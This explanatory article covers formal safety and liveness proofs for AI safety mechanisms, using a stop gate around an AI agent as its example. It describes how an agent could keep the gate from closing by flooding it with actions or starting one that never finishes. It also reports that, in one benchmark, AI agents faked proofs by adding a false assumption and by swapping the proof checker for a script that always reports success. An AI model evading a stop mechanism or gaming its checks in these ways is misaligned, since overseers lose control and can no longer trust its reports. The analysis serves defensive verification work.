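# Liveness and adversarial resistance theorems for safety mechanisms: what they prove and what they assume

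## What does it mean to prove something about a safety mechanism?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. It began in the late 1960s with proofs about single computer programs and later spread to systems in which many programs run at once. More recently, designers of safety mechanisms for artificial intelligence have started using it. A safety mechanism here is a component that limits or stops another system. A common example is a gate around an AI agent, which is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or paying a bill, for other software to carry out. Every action should pass through the gate, which permits or refuses it. Many designs add a switch that lets a person stop the agent.

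Designers sometimes say that a safety mechanism is "formally verified against known failure modes". Two kinds of theorem provide much of the support for that claim. A liveness theorem shows that the mechanism eventually does its job, for instance that the agent halts after somebody presses stop. An adversarial resistance theorem shows that no attacker of a specified kind can defeat the mechanism. Both are about a mathematical description of the machine, so their practical value depends on how well that description matches the real machine.

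### Specifications, models and traces

A formal specification states mathematically what a system may and must do. A model is a mathematical description of the system, its surroundings and any attacker. Verifying the system usually means proving that every run the model allows satisfies the specification. A trace is one such run, written as a sequence of states or events.

Many of these models are state machines. Leslie Lamport's *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) lists the parts of a state machine: the possible states, the states in which a run may begin, a rule for which state may follow which, and a statement of which steps must eventually happen. The list does not include program code. EMILIA Protocol's *We formally verified an AI-safety protocol* (2026) is a vendor's account of its own product, which holds back an agent's irreversible actions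 until a person has signed an approval. The company concedes that its proofs concern the model and that the implementation can still have bugs.

### A gate with a stop

Suppose an AI agent sends actions to a gate, and a human operator can send the gate a stop command. The gate is in one of three modes: Open, Stopping or Closed. It also keeps a count, *n*, of the actions in progress, meaning those it has let through that have not yet finished. It starts Open with *n* = 0, and five kinds of step can follow.

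| Step | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Admit: the agent sends an action and the gate accepts it | the mode is Open and the gate's rules permit the action | *n* rises by 1 |
| Refuse: the agent sends an action and the gate rejects it | the mode is Stopping or Closed, or the rules forbid the action | none |
| Finish: an action in progress takes effect and ends | *n* > 0 | *n* falls by 1 |
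| Stop: the operator asks for a stop | the mode is Open | the mode becomes Stopping |
| Close: the gate shuts | the mode is Stopping and *n* = 0 | the mode becomes Closed |

The gate has a Stopping mode because a stop may arrive while a payment or a file transfer is half done. In the trace Admit, Admit, Stop, Refuse, Finish, Finish, Close, the gate admits two actions, refuses a third that arrives after the stop, and closes once the first two have finished.

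A designer might make three claims about this gate:

- No action takes effect once the gate is Closed (safety).
- Every stop request leads to Closed (liveness).
- Both of these hold whatever the agent sends (adversarial resistance).

Working products face a messier version of the same problem. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) deals with the software that surrounds a language model and runs its tools. Once this harness accepts a stop, no tool should start and no new request should go to the model. If the harness checks for a stop only once per step, a tool can still start after the stop is accepted. Checking again before every tool start and every new request prevents this race but requires more checks. The developers have tested the rule, but one of their stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and they found no cause.

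That race cannot occur in the table, because Admit checks the mode and raises the count in one indivisible step. A gate that checks the mode first and starts the action a moment later is a different machine, so no proof about the table applies to it.

### Safety and liveness

The terms "safety property" and "liveness property" come from *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977). A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport was generalising two older ideas about single programs, that a program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. The older ideas had to be generalised because few of the multiprocess algorithms were supposed to stop.

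Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned the informal idea of liveness into an exact definition and set it beside one for safety. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states; if a program ends, its last state repeats for ever. A property *P* is simply a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Write σ for an infinite run, σᵢ for its first *i* states, α for any finite sequence of states and β for any infinite one. Then:

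- *P* is a safety property if, for every σ outside *P*, there is an *i* such that σᵢβ is outside *P* for every β.
- *P* is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in *P*.

If a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite number of steps, whatever happened in them.

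If an action takes effect while the gate is Closed, the trace up to that point proves the safety claim false. If the gate has been in Stopping for a year, the liveness claim may still be true, since the gate could close in the next second. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, imagine a monitor that watches a run one observation at a time. It can reject a false safety claim after finitely many observations but can never reject a liveness claim. An operator's logs can therefore refute the safety claim about the gate but not the liveness claim. Adding a deadline changes this. "The gate closes within ten seconds of a stop" is a safety property, provided the trace records time, because a trace showing that the gate has not closed more than ten seconds after a stop refutes it. A liveness theorem without a deadline would still hold if the gate took a century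 to close.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties, including safety and liveness properties, for systems in which one agent hands tasks to others. In its example of an automated financial planner, a safety property forbids the investing agent to trade before the planning agent has calculated the risk. A liveness property requires that every user request eventually gets a response.

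Many useful requirements are neither pure safety nor pure liveness, but Alpern and Schneider proved that each is the conjunction of one safety property and one liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the argument doesn't need it. Given a property *P*, let *S* be the set of runs whose every finite beginning has some continuation in *P*. This is a safety property because a run violates it at the first moment when no continuation is in *P*. Let *L* be the set of all runs except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. Every run in *P* is in both *S* and *L*, and every run in both is in *P*, so *P* is their intersection.

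It remains to show that *L* is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning has a continuation in *L*. If a beginning has a continuation in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*. If it has none, it is hopeless, so all its continuations lie outside *S* and therefore in *L*.

One requirement for the gate is that, after a stop, it admits nothing until it is Closed, and that it does become Closed. The safety part is that no Admit step occurs between the stop and Closed, and the liveness part is that the gate eventually reaches Closed. A gate that hangs in Stopping forever and admits nothing satisfies only the safety part, while one that keeps admitting actions for an hour and then closes satisfies only the liveness part. A proof of just one part can therefore hold for a mechanism nobody would want, and the two parts call for different proof methods.

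### Invariants and refinement

The standard way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and preserved by every step, and therefore true in every reachable state. Lamport's first example in 1977 was a buffer with room for *b* messages, which one process fills and another empties. The condition to prove was that the number of messages stays between 0 and *b*. To prove this, one checks the starting state and each step of each process, without following any run from beginning to end.

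For the gate, the invariant is "if the mode is Closed, then *n* = 0". It holds at the start because the mode is Open. Admit happens only in Open and leaves the gate Open. Refuse changes nothing, Stop leads to Stopping, and Close requires *n* = 0. Finish requires *n* > 0, so it cannot happen in Closed if the invariant holds, and in the other modes it does not change the mode. The invariant therefore holds after every step. Since actions take effect only through Finish, none takes effect once the gate is Closed. The argument covers runs of any length and any number of actions in progress.

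The condition "no action has taken effect while Closed" is true in every reachable state, but we can't prove it by showing that each step preserves it. That check has to cover every state the condition allows, including states that no run ever reaches. In one such state, the gate is Closed, three actions are in progress, and no action has yet taken effect while Closed. A Finish step from there would make the condition false. Lamport calls a condition that passes this step-by-step check an inductive invariant, and argues that nobody understands why an algorithm is correct without knowing its inductive invariant.

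Liveness needs another kind of argument, usually one based on a quantity that cannot keep falling forever. While the gate is Stopping, it admits nothing, so *n* can only go down, and once *n* reaches 0 the Close step is possible. The table does not guarantee that Finish and Close ever happen, so the designer must add a fairness assumption, roughly that a step which stays possible eventually occurs.

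Refinement is a proof that an abstract description allows every behaviour of a more detailed system. For example, an engineer might build a gate that keeps a list of the identifiers of running actions instead of just a count. The length of the list then replaces *n* in the table. If every step of the detailed gate matches a row of that table, or changes nothing the table mentions, the detailed gate refines the abstract one and inherits the safety result.

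### Model checkers and proof assistants

One kind of software that helps with these proofs is a model checker, which searches the states of a model. TLC, the best-known model checker for Lamport's specification language TLA+, explores every reachable state of a finite version of the model. If a state violates the invariant, TLC prints a counterexample, which is a trace leading to that state. With the gate's count capped at 3, there are twelve combinations of mode and count, and the search reaches nine. The three it never reaches are Closed with one, two or three actions in progress, which restates the safety result. The search does not cover a count of 4. Users of model checkers often rely on the rule of thumb that most design errors show up in small cases, and EMILIA Protocol defends its bounded checks on that ground.

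Much of the appeal of checking a formal model is that it can produce counterexamples. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) modelled five protocols that AI agents use to communicate with tools and with each other, and checked them against 11 security principles. They found 33 violations in the specifications, then turned the counterexample traces into tests of real software. They separately classify counterexamples that result from an unsupported assumption in the model and correspond to no real flaw. A wrong assumption can also hide a real flaw, because the check then produces no counterexample to reveal it.

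A proof assistant checks a written proof line by line. Someone has to supply the proof, with or without the program's help, but the result can cover systems of any size. *Formal Verification of Blockchain Nonforking* (2025) reports a proof, in the theorem prover ACL2, that the shared ledger in its model never splits into rival versions. The proof holds for runs of any length and states of any size, even as participants join and leave, and ACL2 checks it in one minute. The paper also notes that machine checking has uncovered errors in published proofs of similar protocols, which is a good reason not to rely on careful readers alone. If a proof attempt fails, however, the person writing it often learns less than they would from a model checker, because the claim may be false or they may not have found the right invariant yet.

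Writing the proof used to take the most work. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a process in which a person writes the specification, an AI system produces the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms the proof. That leaves the person responsible for getting the specification right.

### What the two labels mean, and what "known failure modes" covers

Some authors use the terms "extended liveness theorem" and "adversarial resistance theorem", but neither is standard, so readers should look for the accompanying definition.

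An extended liveness theorem here means a liveness theorem that still holds under stated faults or attacks, or after recovery from them. For the gate, it might state that every stop leads to Closed even if the gate crashes and restarts a few times on the way. The idea is older than the term. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) treats the requirement "once faults stop occurring, the system eventually recovers" as a particular kind of liveness property. A run satisfies this requirement automatically if its faults never stop. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses the phrase "conditional liveness" for agents that must reach agreement, and warns that a liveness claim without a timing assumption is false.

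An adversarial resistance theorem establishes that a stated property holds no matter what an attacker from a defined class does. The adversary model defines that class by specifying what the attacker can see, send, control and compute. The AI safety researcher Steve Omohundro has similarly described the aim as designing systems so that adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria.

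The gate's adversary model is narrow. The agent can send any action at any time, but it cannot change the mode or the count. Under that model, the safety claim holds whatever the agent sends, because the invariant proof doesn't depend on which action arrives or why. The liveness claim can fail. A fairness assumption about the gate's own Close step handles an agent that floods the gate with requests, but the agent could also get an action admitted that never ends, which would leave the gate in Stopping with *n* = 1. Ruling this out by assuming that every action finishes amounts to assuming that the attacker will not try it. As it stands, the third claim therefore holds for safety but not for liveness. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that its own design's invariants hold whatever the agents propose, but leaves liveness to separate work.

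A known failure mode is a way the mechanism can fail that somebody has described in advance. "Formally verified against known failure modes" usually means that the designer has listed failures *F*₁ to *F*ₖ and proved a theorem for each, showing that it cannot occur in the model. Zheng and Zhang's study follows this pattern, with one invariant and one separate check for each of the 11 principles. So does EMILIA Protocol's product, with 26 properties in TLA+, one of which is that nobody can reuse an approval given for one action to authorise another.

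In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) start from three classes of threat: an AI that errs, one that somebody manipulates, and one that attacks its own controls. They combine a formal proof with an enumeration of attack paths and conclude that their framework eliminates "all identified attack vectors", which covers only the attacks they identified. They also assume that the AI runs on separate hardware from the system it commands, that it attacks only through software and networks, and that people can write rules good enough to cover the foreseeable risks.

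*Subversion resistance for free from formal verification*, a post on an online forum, argues that it is impractical to characterise every attack on an important system, let alone prove a defence against each. It proposes proving instead that the program behaves correctly in all its executions, which would cover the attacks together without listing them. For the gate, that would mean a refinement proof that the finished code takes only the steps in the table. Neither kind of proof would cover an agent that got its operator to switch off the computer running the gate, because the table does not contain that step.

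## What does a liveness theorem establish, and how is it proved?

A liveness theorem about the gate establishes that every stop leads to Closed, assuming that certain steps occur. Without that assumption the theorem would be false, because a run in which the operator presses stop and no further step occurs still obeys every row of the table. The theorem is therefore only as believable as its assumptions about which steps occur.

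### "Leads to" and fairness

Computer scientists write □*P* for "*P* holds from now on" and ◇*P* for "*P* holds now or at some later moment". The formula *P* ⇝ *Q*, read "*P* leads to *Q*", is short for □(*P* ⇒ ◇*Q*): whenever *P* holds, *Q* holds then or later. The gate's liveness claim is

mode = Stopping ⇝ mode = Closed.

The assumptions behind such a claim are usually fairness assumptions. Lamport (2000), in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, defines the two standard kinds for a step *A*, which is "enabled" in a state if it could happen next:

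- Weak fairness is ◇□(Enabled *A*) ⇒ □◇*A*. If *A* at some point becomes enabled for good, it happens infinitely often.
- Strong fairness is □◇(Enabled *A*) ⇒ □◇*A*. If *A* is enabled infinitely often, even with interruptions, it happens infinitely often.

The difference between weak and strong fairness matters when a step is possible only intermittently. If several programs share a lock, one of them may repeatedly find it free and then taken. Weak fairness allows that program to wait forever, because the lock never stays free, but strong fairness rules this out. A gate that closes only once can still meet a condition that requires Close steps "infinitely often", because closing makes a further Close step impossible and the condition no longer applies.

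### Proving that the gate closes

Assume weak fairness for Finish and for Close, and suppose three actions are in progress when the stop arrives. In Stopping with *n* = 3, Admit and Stop are impossible because both need the mode to be Open, and Close is impossible because it needs *n* = 0. Refuse changes nothing. Only Finish can change the state, and it stays possible until it happens, so by weak fairness it does happen and *n* becomes 2. The same argument takes *n* from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Close is then possible and stays possible, so by weak fairness the gate closes:

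(Stopping, *n* = 3) ⇝ (Stopping, *n* = 2) ⇝ (Stopping, *n* = 1) ⇝ (Stopping, *n* = 0) ⇝ Closed.

The same rule, WF1, proves each link. It requires that the helpful step stay possible until it happens, that this step lead to the next state in the chain, and that no other step lead anywhere else. Because "leads to" is transitive, proving every link proves the whole claim.

To cover any number of actions, the designer uses a ranking function, which assigns each state a value from a set in which values cannot keep falling forever, such as the whole numbers from 0 upwards. Here the ranking function is *n*, which each Finish lowers by 1. The set can't include all positive fractions, because a value could then fall from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on forever. More complicated systems often need a pair of numbers, compared by the first number and, if those are equal, by the second. A system that retries failed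 jobs might use (retries left, jobs waiting). A retry can then add jobs to the queue and still lower the pair, because it uses up one of the retries.

An engineer who refines the gate into working code inherits the safety result but not the liveness result. Code that does nothing, even when someone presses the stop button, takes no step outside the table, so it counts as a refinement in the ordinary sense. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* gives the stronger condition the engineer needs. If a run of the detailed system meets that system's liveness assumptions, then some run of the abstract system must meet the abstract system's liveness assumptions and have the same externally visible record.

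### A gate that never closes

Now change one row, so that the gate also accepts new actions while Stopping. A designer might do this with good intentions, for instance to let a half-finished transfer send the follow-up action it needs. The agent can then produce this run:

Admit, Stop, Admit, Finish, Admit, Finish, Admit, Finish, …

After the stop, the count alternates between 1 and 2 and never reaches 0. Every action may finish promptly, so the run satisfies fairness for Finish. Close is never possible, so the run also satisfies both weak and strong fairness for Close. The proof fails at the link from *n* = 1 to *n* = 0, because Admit can raise the count.

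If the agent repeatedly lets the count reach 0 but always sends another action before the gate shuts, the count keeps alternating between 1 and 0. Close then becomes possible infinitely often but never stays possible. Weak fairness for Close allows this run, but strong fairness excludes it.

Excluding the run in which the count never reaches 0 requires a stronger assumption. Lamport defines hyperfairness for a step *A* as the assumption that *A* happens infinitely often if the system is infinitely often in a state from which some sequence of steps would make *A* possible. In Stopping, a few Finish steps with no Admit between them would always make Close possible. Hyperfairness for Close therefore rules out the endless run, and the theorem holds.

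The proof assumes that the agent will eventually leave a gap. One defence of such assumptions is probabilistic. If the agent leaves a gap with probability at least *p* > 0 at every opportunity, whatever has happened before, the chance that it has left none after *k* opportunities is at most (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which approaches zero as *k* grows. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) objects that this argument relies on probabilities that the model leaves out.

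When the agent chooses what to send, there may be no such *p*. Suppose its chance of leaving a gap is 1/4 at the first opportunity, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, each independent of the others. The chance is never zero, but the probability that the gate never closes is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2. An agent trying to keep working can leave no gaps at all, and an agent without hostile aims would do the same if it had an endless list of chores.

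Some specialists distrust fairness assumptions in general. *Justness* (2019) describes them as "by default unwarranted" and gives the example of Bart, who is waiting for a beer while other customers order theirs. *Reactive Temporal Logic* (2020) explains that weak fairness guarantees Bart a beer only by ruling out the infinite runs in which he does not get one. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) argues that weaker assumptions are easier to defend. Two such assumptions are progress and justness, though neither would guarantee Bart a beer. Progress means, roughly, that a system does not halt while it can still act, and justness means that a possible step happens unless something else uses a resource it needs.

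*Structure Preserving Bisimilarity, Supporting an Operational Petri Net Semantics of CCSP* (2015) notes that one can assume fairness for some repeated choices and not for others. For the gate, it is sensible to assume fairness for its own steps but not for the agent's. The designer can make weak fairness for Close true by having the gate check whether it can close before it reads each new request. Nobody can guarantee fairness in the agent's choice of what to send, so the better repair is to bar new actions while Stopping.

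### Deadlock and livelock

A system is deadlocked when it still has work to do but can take no step that would advance that work. In livelock, as in the endless run above, steps keep happening but the required event never does. The original gate could deadlock if an admitted transfer needed a follow-up action to finish. The gate would refuse that action because it was Stopping, the transfer would keep waiting for the action, and *n* would stay at 1.

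A model checker can find a deadlock by searching for a reachable state from which nothing useful can happen, which is a safety check. To find a livelock, it has to search for a loop. Every endless run of a finite model revisits some state, so a counterexample to a liveness claim consists of a loop and a path to it. For the altered gate, the loop is Admit followed by Finish, and it can repeat forever because the model allows the same two steps every time.

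Some work on AI agents checks only for deadlock and other safety violations. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote coordination protocols for groups of agents and repaired them using counterexamples from the model checker TLC. All 48 protocols eventually passed, 30 of them at the first attempt. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. In a typical case, a coordinating agent exited after a fixed number of messages while another agent was still retrying a failed job, so no agent was left to read the last message.

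The checks did not cover livelock, starvation (one participant waiting forever while others proceed) or guaranteed termination. The models declare weak fairness, which has no effect on safety checks. Xia and colleagues explain that requiring termination would reject correct designs, because a legitimate protocol may loop indefinitely, for example when a reviewer keeps rejecting drafts. That is a good reason not to require every run to finish, but a weaker one for leaving out liveness altogether, because one could still prove that the work finishes if the reviewer eventually accepts, or that a stop works however often the reviewer rejects.

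The safety checks still helped in practice. In 270 runs on 15 tasks, deadlock or livelock ended 31.1% of runs with unverified protocols and 14.1% with verified ones. The missing liveness checks may not explain the remaining failures, since the monitoring software did not force agents to follow the verified order of steps.

### Deadlines

A guarantee that an agent will "eventually" stop sets no deadline, so it is not enough for an operator waiting for the agent to stop. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to fairness for a related reason, that no finite observation could ever refute it. Schneider and Lamport replied in *Another Position Paper on Fairness* (1988) that the same argument would make it meaningless to require that a program terminate. They later wrote that the real argument for fairness is its usefulness in reasoning about concurrent systems.

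In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger propose an assumption between ordinary weak fairness and a known bound on delay. Ordinary weak fairness allows a step to wait through 10 other steps, then 100, then 1,000, with no limit. Under finitary weak fairness, each run has some bound *k* such that no step that remains possible is put off more than *k* times in a row. With three actions in progress, the gate needs three Finish steps and one Close, so it closes within 4(*k* + 1) steps of the stop. But nobody knows *k* in advance, and the bound counts steps rather than seconds.

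Proving a safety property such as "the gate closes within 5 seconds of a stop" requires timing assumptions instead of fairness. Suppose every action takes at most 4 seconds, all actions run at the same time, and the gate closes within half a second of *n* reaching 0. The gate then closes within 4.5 seconds. If the tools run the actions one after another, three actions could take 12 seconds, and the property does not hold. The designer would then need shorter actions or a limit on how many the gate admits. A timeout that kills slow actions would also enforce the deadline, but it could leave payments half done, which the Stopping mode is meant to prevent.

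### When the assumption contains the conclusion

An assumption that seems to be only a modest claim about tools can have the same effect as assuming that the gate closes. If we add a step called Hang to the original table, after which one of the actions in progress can never finish, the theorem fails. We can make it hold again by assuming that once the gate is Stopping, the count eventually reaches 0. But this works only because the assumption removes from the model every run in which an action hangs and the operator presses stop.

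A condition called machine closure rules out this mistake. Let *S* be the safety property that the table defines and *L* the added assumption. The pair (*S*, *L*) is machine closed if every finite run that satisfies *S* can continue into an infinite run that satisfies both *S* and *L*. The run Admit, Hang, Stop satisfies *S*, but no continuation brings the count to 0, so the pair is not machine closed. *Machine Closure* (2020) compares the problem to a maze, where a walker who sees only the next move cannot know that a turning leads to a dead end.

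*Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives an example in which a variable *x* starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. An added assumption requires *x* to be odd infinitely often. Once *x* is multiplied by an even number, it can never be odd again, so the assumption rules out multiplying by 2, 4 or 6, which someone reading only the list of allowed steps would not notice.

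A designer can meet this condition by assuming only weak or strong fairness for steps the specification itself allows. Lamport proves that such assumptions are always machine closed. If the designer assumes only weak fairness for Finish and one action hangs, Finish becomes impossible once the other actions are done. The assumption then requires nothing further, so the proof fails, as it should.

An assumption can be machine closed and still assume the conclusion. For the altered gate that accepts actions while Stopping, one could assume that every stop leads to Closed. This is word for word the conclusion, but it is machine closed because, from any point in any run, the actions in progress could all finish and the gate could close. Hyperfairness for Close is machine closed for the same reason. Machine closure establishes only that the system could still do what the assumption requires. The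 operator needs to know whether the gate will close whatever the agent sends.

### How hard are these proofs now?

Liveness proofs used to be rare for large systems because experts had to write each one by hand. AI systems now produce many of them, and two benchmarks from late 2026 measure how well they do it.

Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, translated TLA+ specifications from public repositories into the language of Verus, a program verifier for Rust. They tested eleven models on 40 tasks, ten for each of four types of property. Each task came in two versions, one that a conventional program had translated and one that a language model had. A model got three tries per version, with up to ten verification attempts in each. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved all 40 tasks in both versions. Across all eleven models, liveness was the hardest type:

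| Type of property | Solved, program's translation (of 110) | Solved, language model's translation (of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 76 | 78 |
| Variables keep values of the right type | 73 | 75 |
| Invariant | 75 | 75 |
| Liveness | 58 | 62 |

The liveness tasks were not much longer than the safety tasks. Strelbytska and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in using the fairness assumptions, which requires reasoning about whole runs. GPT-5.6-terra, for example, solved all ten invariant tasks in the program's translation but only four of the liveness tasks. In their much larger collection of translated properties, their system proved 2,245 of 3,440 invariants but only 304 of 809 liveness properties, though some of the unproved properties may be false.

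*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+. It gave AI agents a specification and a theorem that they could not edit, and the agents had to find the invariants and intermediate lemmas themselves. An agent could also disprove the theorem with a counterexample. The benchmark needed its safeguards because one agent added a false assumption from which anything follows, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 theorems within three tries, and GPT-6 Astra proved 30.

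Nine of the 70 were liveness theorems, and both models proved eight of them. That is a much higher rate than for safety theorems, of which GPT-6.1 Sol proved 23 of 60. However, all eight concern one system, the FLASH protocol for keeping processors' copies of data consistent. Their proofs are short and resemble the gate's. To show that a pending message eventually arrives, GPT-6.1 Sol proved that delivery is possible while the message is pending and that delivery clears it, then applied weak fairness. The other seven proofs repeat or chain this pattern.

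None of the AI models proved the ninth theorem, which states that no processor waits forever in a model of how processors update their records of memory addresses. The specification assumes weak fairness for each processor's ordinary steps and strong fairness for taking locks. GPT-6 Astra proved the same system's safety theorem with 30 supporting lemmas. For liveness, it needed to show that loops end and that processors eventually release their locks, but it could not prove that the steps covered by the fairness assumptions were possible when required. It finally submitted a one-line proof, which the checker rejected.

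The top scores on the two benchmarks differ so much partly because their designers chose tasks differently. Strelbytska and colleagues used only properties that their own system had already proved, while Cheng and colleagues remove tasks once AI agents can solve them easily. On this evidence, proving liveness for something as small as the gate is now routine, but the best models tested can still fail to prove it for a system with many interacting locks and loops. Neither benchmark measures whether the fairness assumptions are true of any real system, because the specifications include them as given.

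## When does liveness survive faults and attacks?

The proof that the gate closes assumed that the computer running it keeps working. If that computer crashes just after the operator presses stop, the stop command may be lost. Designers usually guard against this by running copies of the gate on several servers, which then have to agree on whether each payment goes ahead. When a stop and a payment arrive at almost the same moment, one server may receive the stop first and another the payment. Computer scientists call the problem of reaching agreement consensus. A liveness theorem for the copied gate has to show that the servers reach a decision even if some of them crash or send false messages.

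### Why one possible crash rules out a guarantee

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no protocol can guarantee an answer if messages may take arbitrarily long and one server may crash. This holds even if every message eventually arrives, unaltered and exactly once, and a faulty server simply stops. The proof assumes that the servers have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell whether another server has crashed or is only slow.

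Suppose each server starts with a vote, 0 to refuse the payment or 1 to admit it, and then follows deterministic rules. The theorem is that no protocol can meet all three of these requirements: two servers never decide differently, each decision is possible for some set of starting votes, and some server decides in every run with at most one crash.

The proof supposes that such a protocol exists and constructs a run in which nobody ever decides. Call a situation open if either decision can still follow from it, and settled if only one can. (Fischer and colleagues use the words "bivalent" and "univalent".)

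At least one starting situation must be open, meaning that the votes alone don't settle the outcome. Suppose instead that they always did. If we change a set of votes that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, one server at a time, then at some point changing a single server's vote must switch the outcome. But if that server crashes before sending anything, the others have no information about its vote, so they decide the same way in both cases, which contradicts the assumption.

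From an open situation, the network can always keep the outcome open. For any message *m* waiting for a server *p*, the network can deliver *m*, perhaps after a delay, and leave the outcome open. If this were false, delivering *m* would settle the outcome whenever it happened. There would then be two situations, one step apart, where delivering *m* settles the outcome as 0 in the first and as 1 in the second.

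- If the step between them belongs to a server other than *p*, it can come before or after the delivery of *m* with the same result. Taking it afterwards would turn an outcome settled as 0 into one settled as 1, which is impossible.
- If the step belongs to *p*, let *p* go quiet before taking it. The others cannot distinguish this from a crash, so they must decide without *p*. But *p* can still wake up and either receive *m* at once, which settles the outcome as 0, or take the other step first, which settles it as 1. Both cannot be open once the others have decided.

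The network can now go round the servers in turn, delivering the oldest message waiting for each, but delaying each delivery so that the outcome stays open. In the resulting run, every server keeps working and every message arrives, but no server ever decides. This run is possible, even though no server crashes in it, because the protocol must be able to carry on if any one server does crash. Weak fairness does not rule out the run, because every step that stays possible eventually happens.

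Fischer and colleagues concluded that every protocol by which database servers agree on whether to record a transaction has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow server can keep all the others waiting indefinitely. To get round this in practice, they suggested more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as a decision with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of servers are running at the start and none of them crashes later.

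### Partial synchrony

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) introduced the timing assumption that designers now commonly use, called partial synchrony. Let Δ be an upper limit on how long a message takes. In one version of the assumption, Δ exists but the designer does not know it. In the other, the designer knows Δ, but it applies only after some unknown moment, the global stabilisation time. Before then, messages may arrive late or never.

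If the designer does not know Δ and guesses too low, a protocol that treats every server slower than the guess as crashed could soon exclude all of them. Dwork and colleagues instead make each round of messages one step longer than the last, so that the rounds eventually become long enough.

In the second version, the servers must decide once the network has stabilised, and they must never disagree. A protocol proved correct for networks that eventually stabilise also stays safe if the network never does. If two servers decided differently in a run that never stabilises, the same disagreement would occur in a run that is identical up to that point and stabilises just afterwards. The proof covers that second run and rules out the disagreement.

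Dwork and colleagues also calculate how long a decision takes. With *n* servers, their protocol for crashes needs at most 4(*n* + 1)(*n* + Δ) steps after the network stabilises, which is 280 steps for four servers and a Δ of 10. The network has to stay stable only for that long. This bound is more useful than a guarantee that the servers will decide eventually, but nobody can observe when stabilisation happens and the count starts. An operator who presses stop during a network fault therefore has no guarantee of when the servers will act until the fault is over.

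### Why hostile servers require *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

The faulty servers considered so far have only stopped. An attacker who takes over a server can do worse, such as making it send one server a vote to admit a payment and another a vote to refuse it. Specialists call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine fault.

Suppose that *f* of the *n* servers may be hostile, and that a decision takes effect once *q* servers, called a quorum, have approved it. The quorum has to satisfy two needs:

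- Any two quorums must share an honest server, because an honest server will not approve two contradictory decisions. Two groups of *q* servers chosen from *n* have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. All of those could be hostile unless 2*q* − *n* > *f*.
- The honest servers must be able to form a quorum by themselves, because the hostile ones may stay silent. That requires *q* ≤ *n* − *f*.

The second condition gives 2*q* − *n* ≤ *n* − 2*f*. Together with the first, this means *n* − 2*f* > *f*, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

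For one hostile server, the smallest possible number is four, with a quorum of three:

| Servers | Quorum | Two quorums share at least | What one hostile server can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 servers | neither block a decision nor cause two contradictory ones |
| 3 | 3 | 3 servers | block every decision by staying silent |
| 3 | 2 | 1 server | get two contradictory decisions approved |

Suppose the servers in the last row are A, B and C, and B is hostile. B sends A an approval of the payment and sends C a refusal, while messages between A and C are slow. A and B now form a quorum for admitting the payment, and B and C form one for refusing it. A cannot protect itself by waiting for C, because C might be the faulty server and never answer.

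Dwork and colleagues use essentially this scenario to prove that no protocol can do better under partial synchrony. Unforgeable signatures do not help, although they do when every message is sure to arrive within a known time. If servers can crash but never send false messages, two quorums need only one member in common, and the same calculation gives *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1, so three servers can survive one crash.

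*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) applies the bound to AI agents that must agree before acting on a company's computer systems. Each agent negotiates only with the components it directly depends on. Goujon cites a measurement that the median service calls four others, and infers groups of about five, which can withstand one hostile member, while a group of three can withstand none. The paper assumes partial synchrony but doesn't specify how agents would recover from a period of slow messages, and it leaves open how to prove that they finish.

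### Recovery after the limit has been exceeded

A theorem for at most *f* hostile servers gives no guarantee if there are *f* + 1. In *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) ask how much a protocol can still guarantee in that case. They study servers that keep a shared, ordered record of transactions, and count how many times an attacker can make honest servers finalise contradictory records.

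The method relies on signatures. Suppose there are nine servers and a quorum is six. Any two quorums share at least three servers, so if quorums approve two contradictory records, at least three servers have signed both, and their signatures prove their guilt. The recovery procedure gets the honest servers to agree on who is guilty, removes those servers, undoes recent transactions and restarts the protocol with the rest. If four of the nine were hostile, at most one hostile server remains among six, which is below the one-third limit, so a second contradiction cannot happen.

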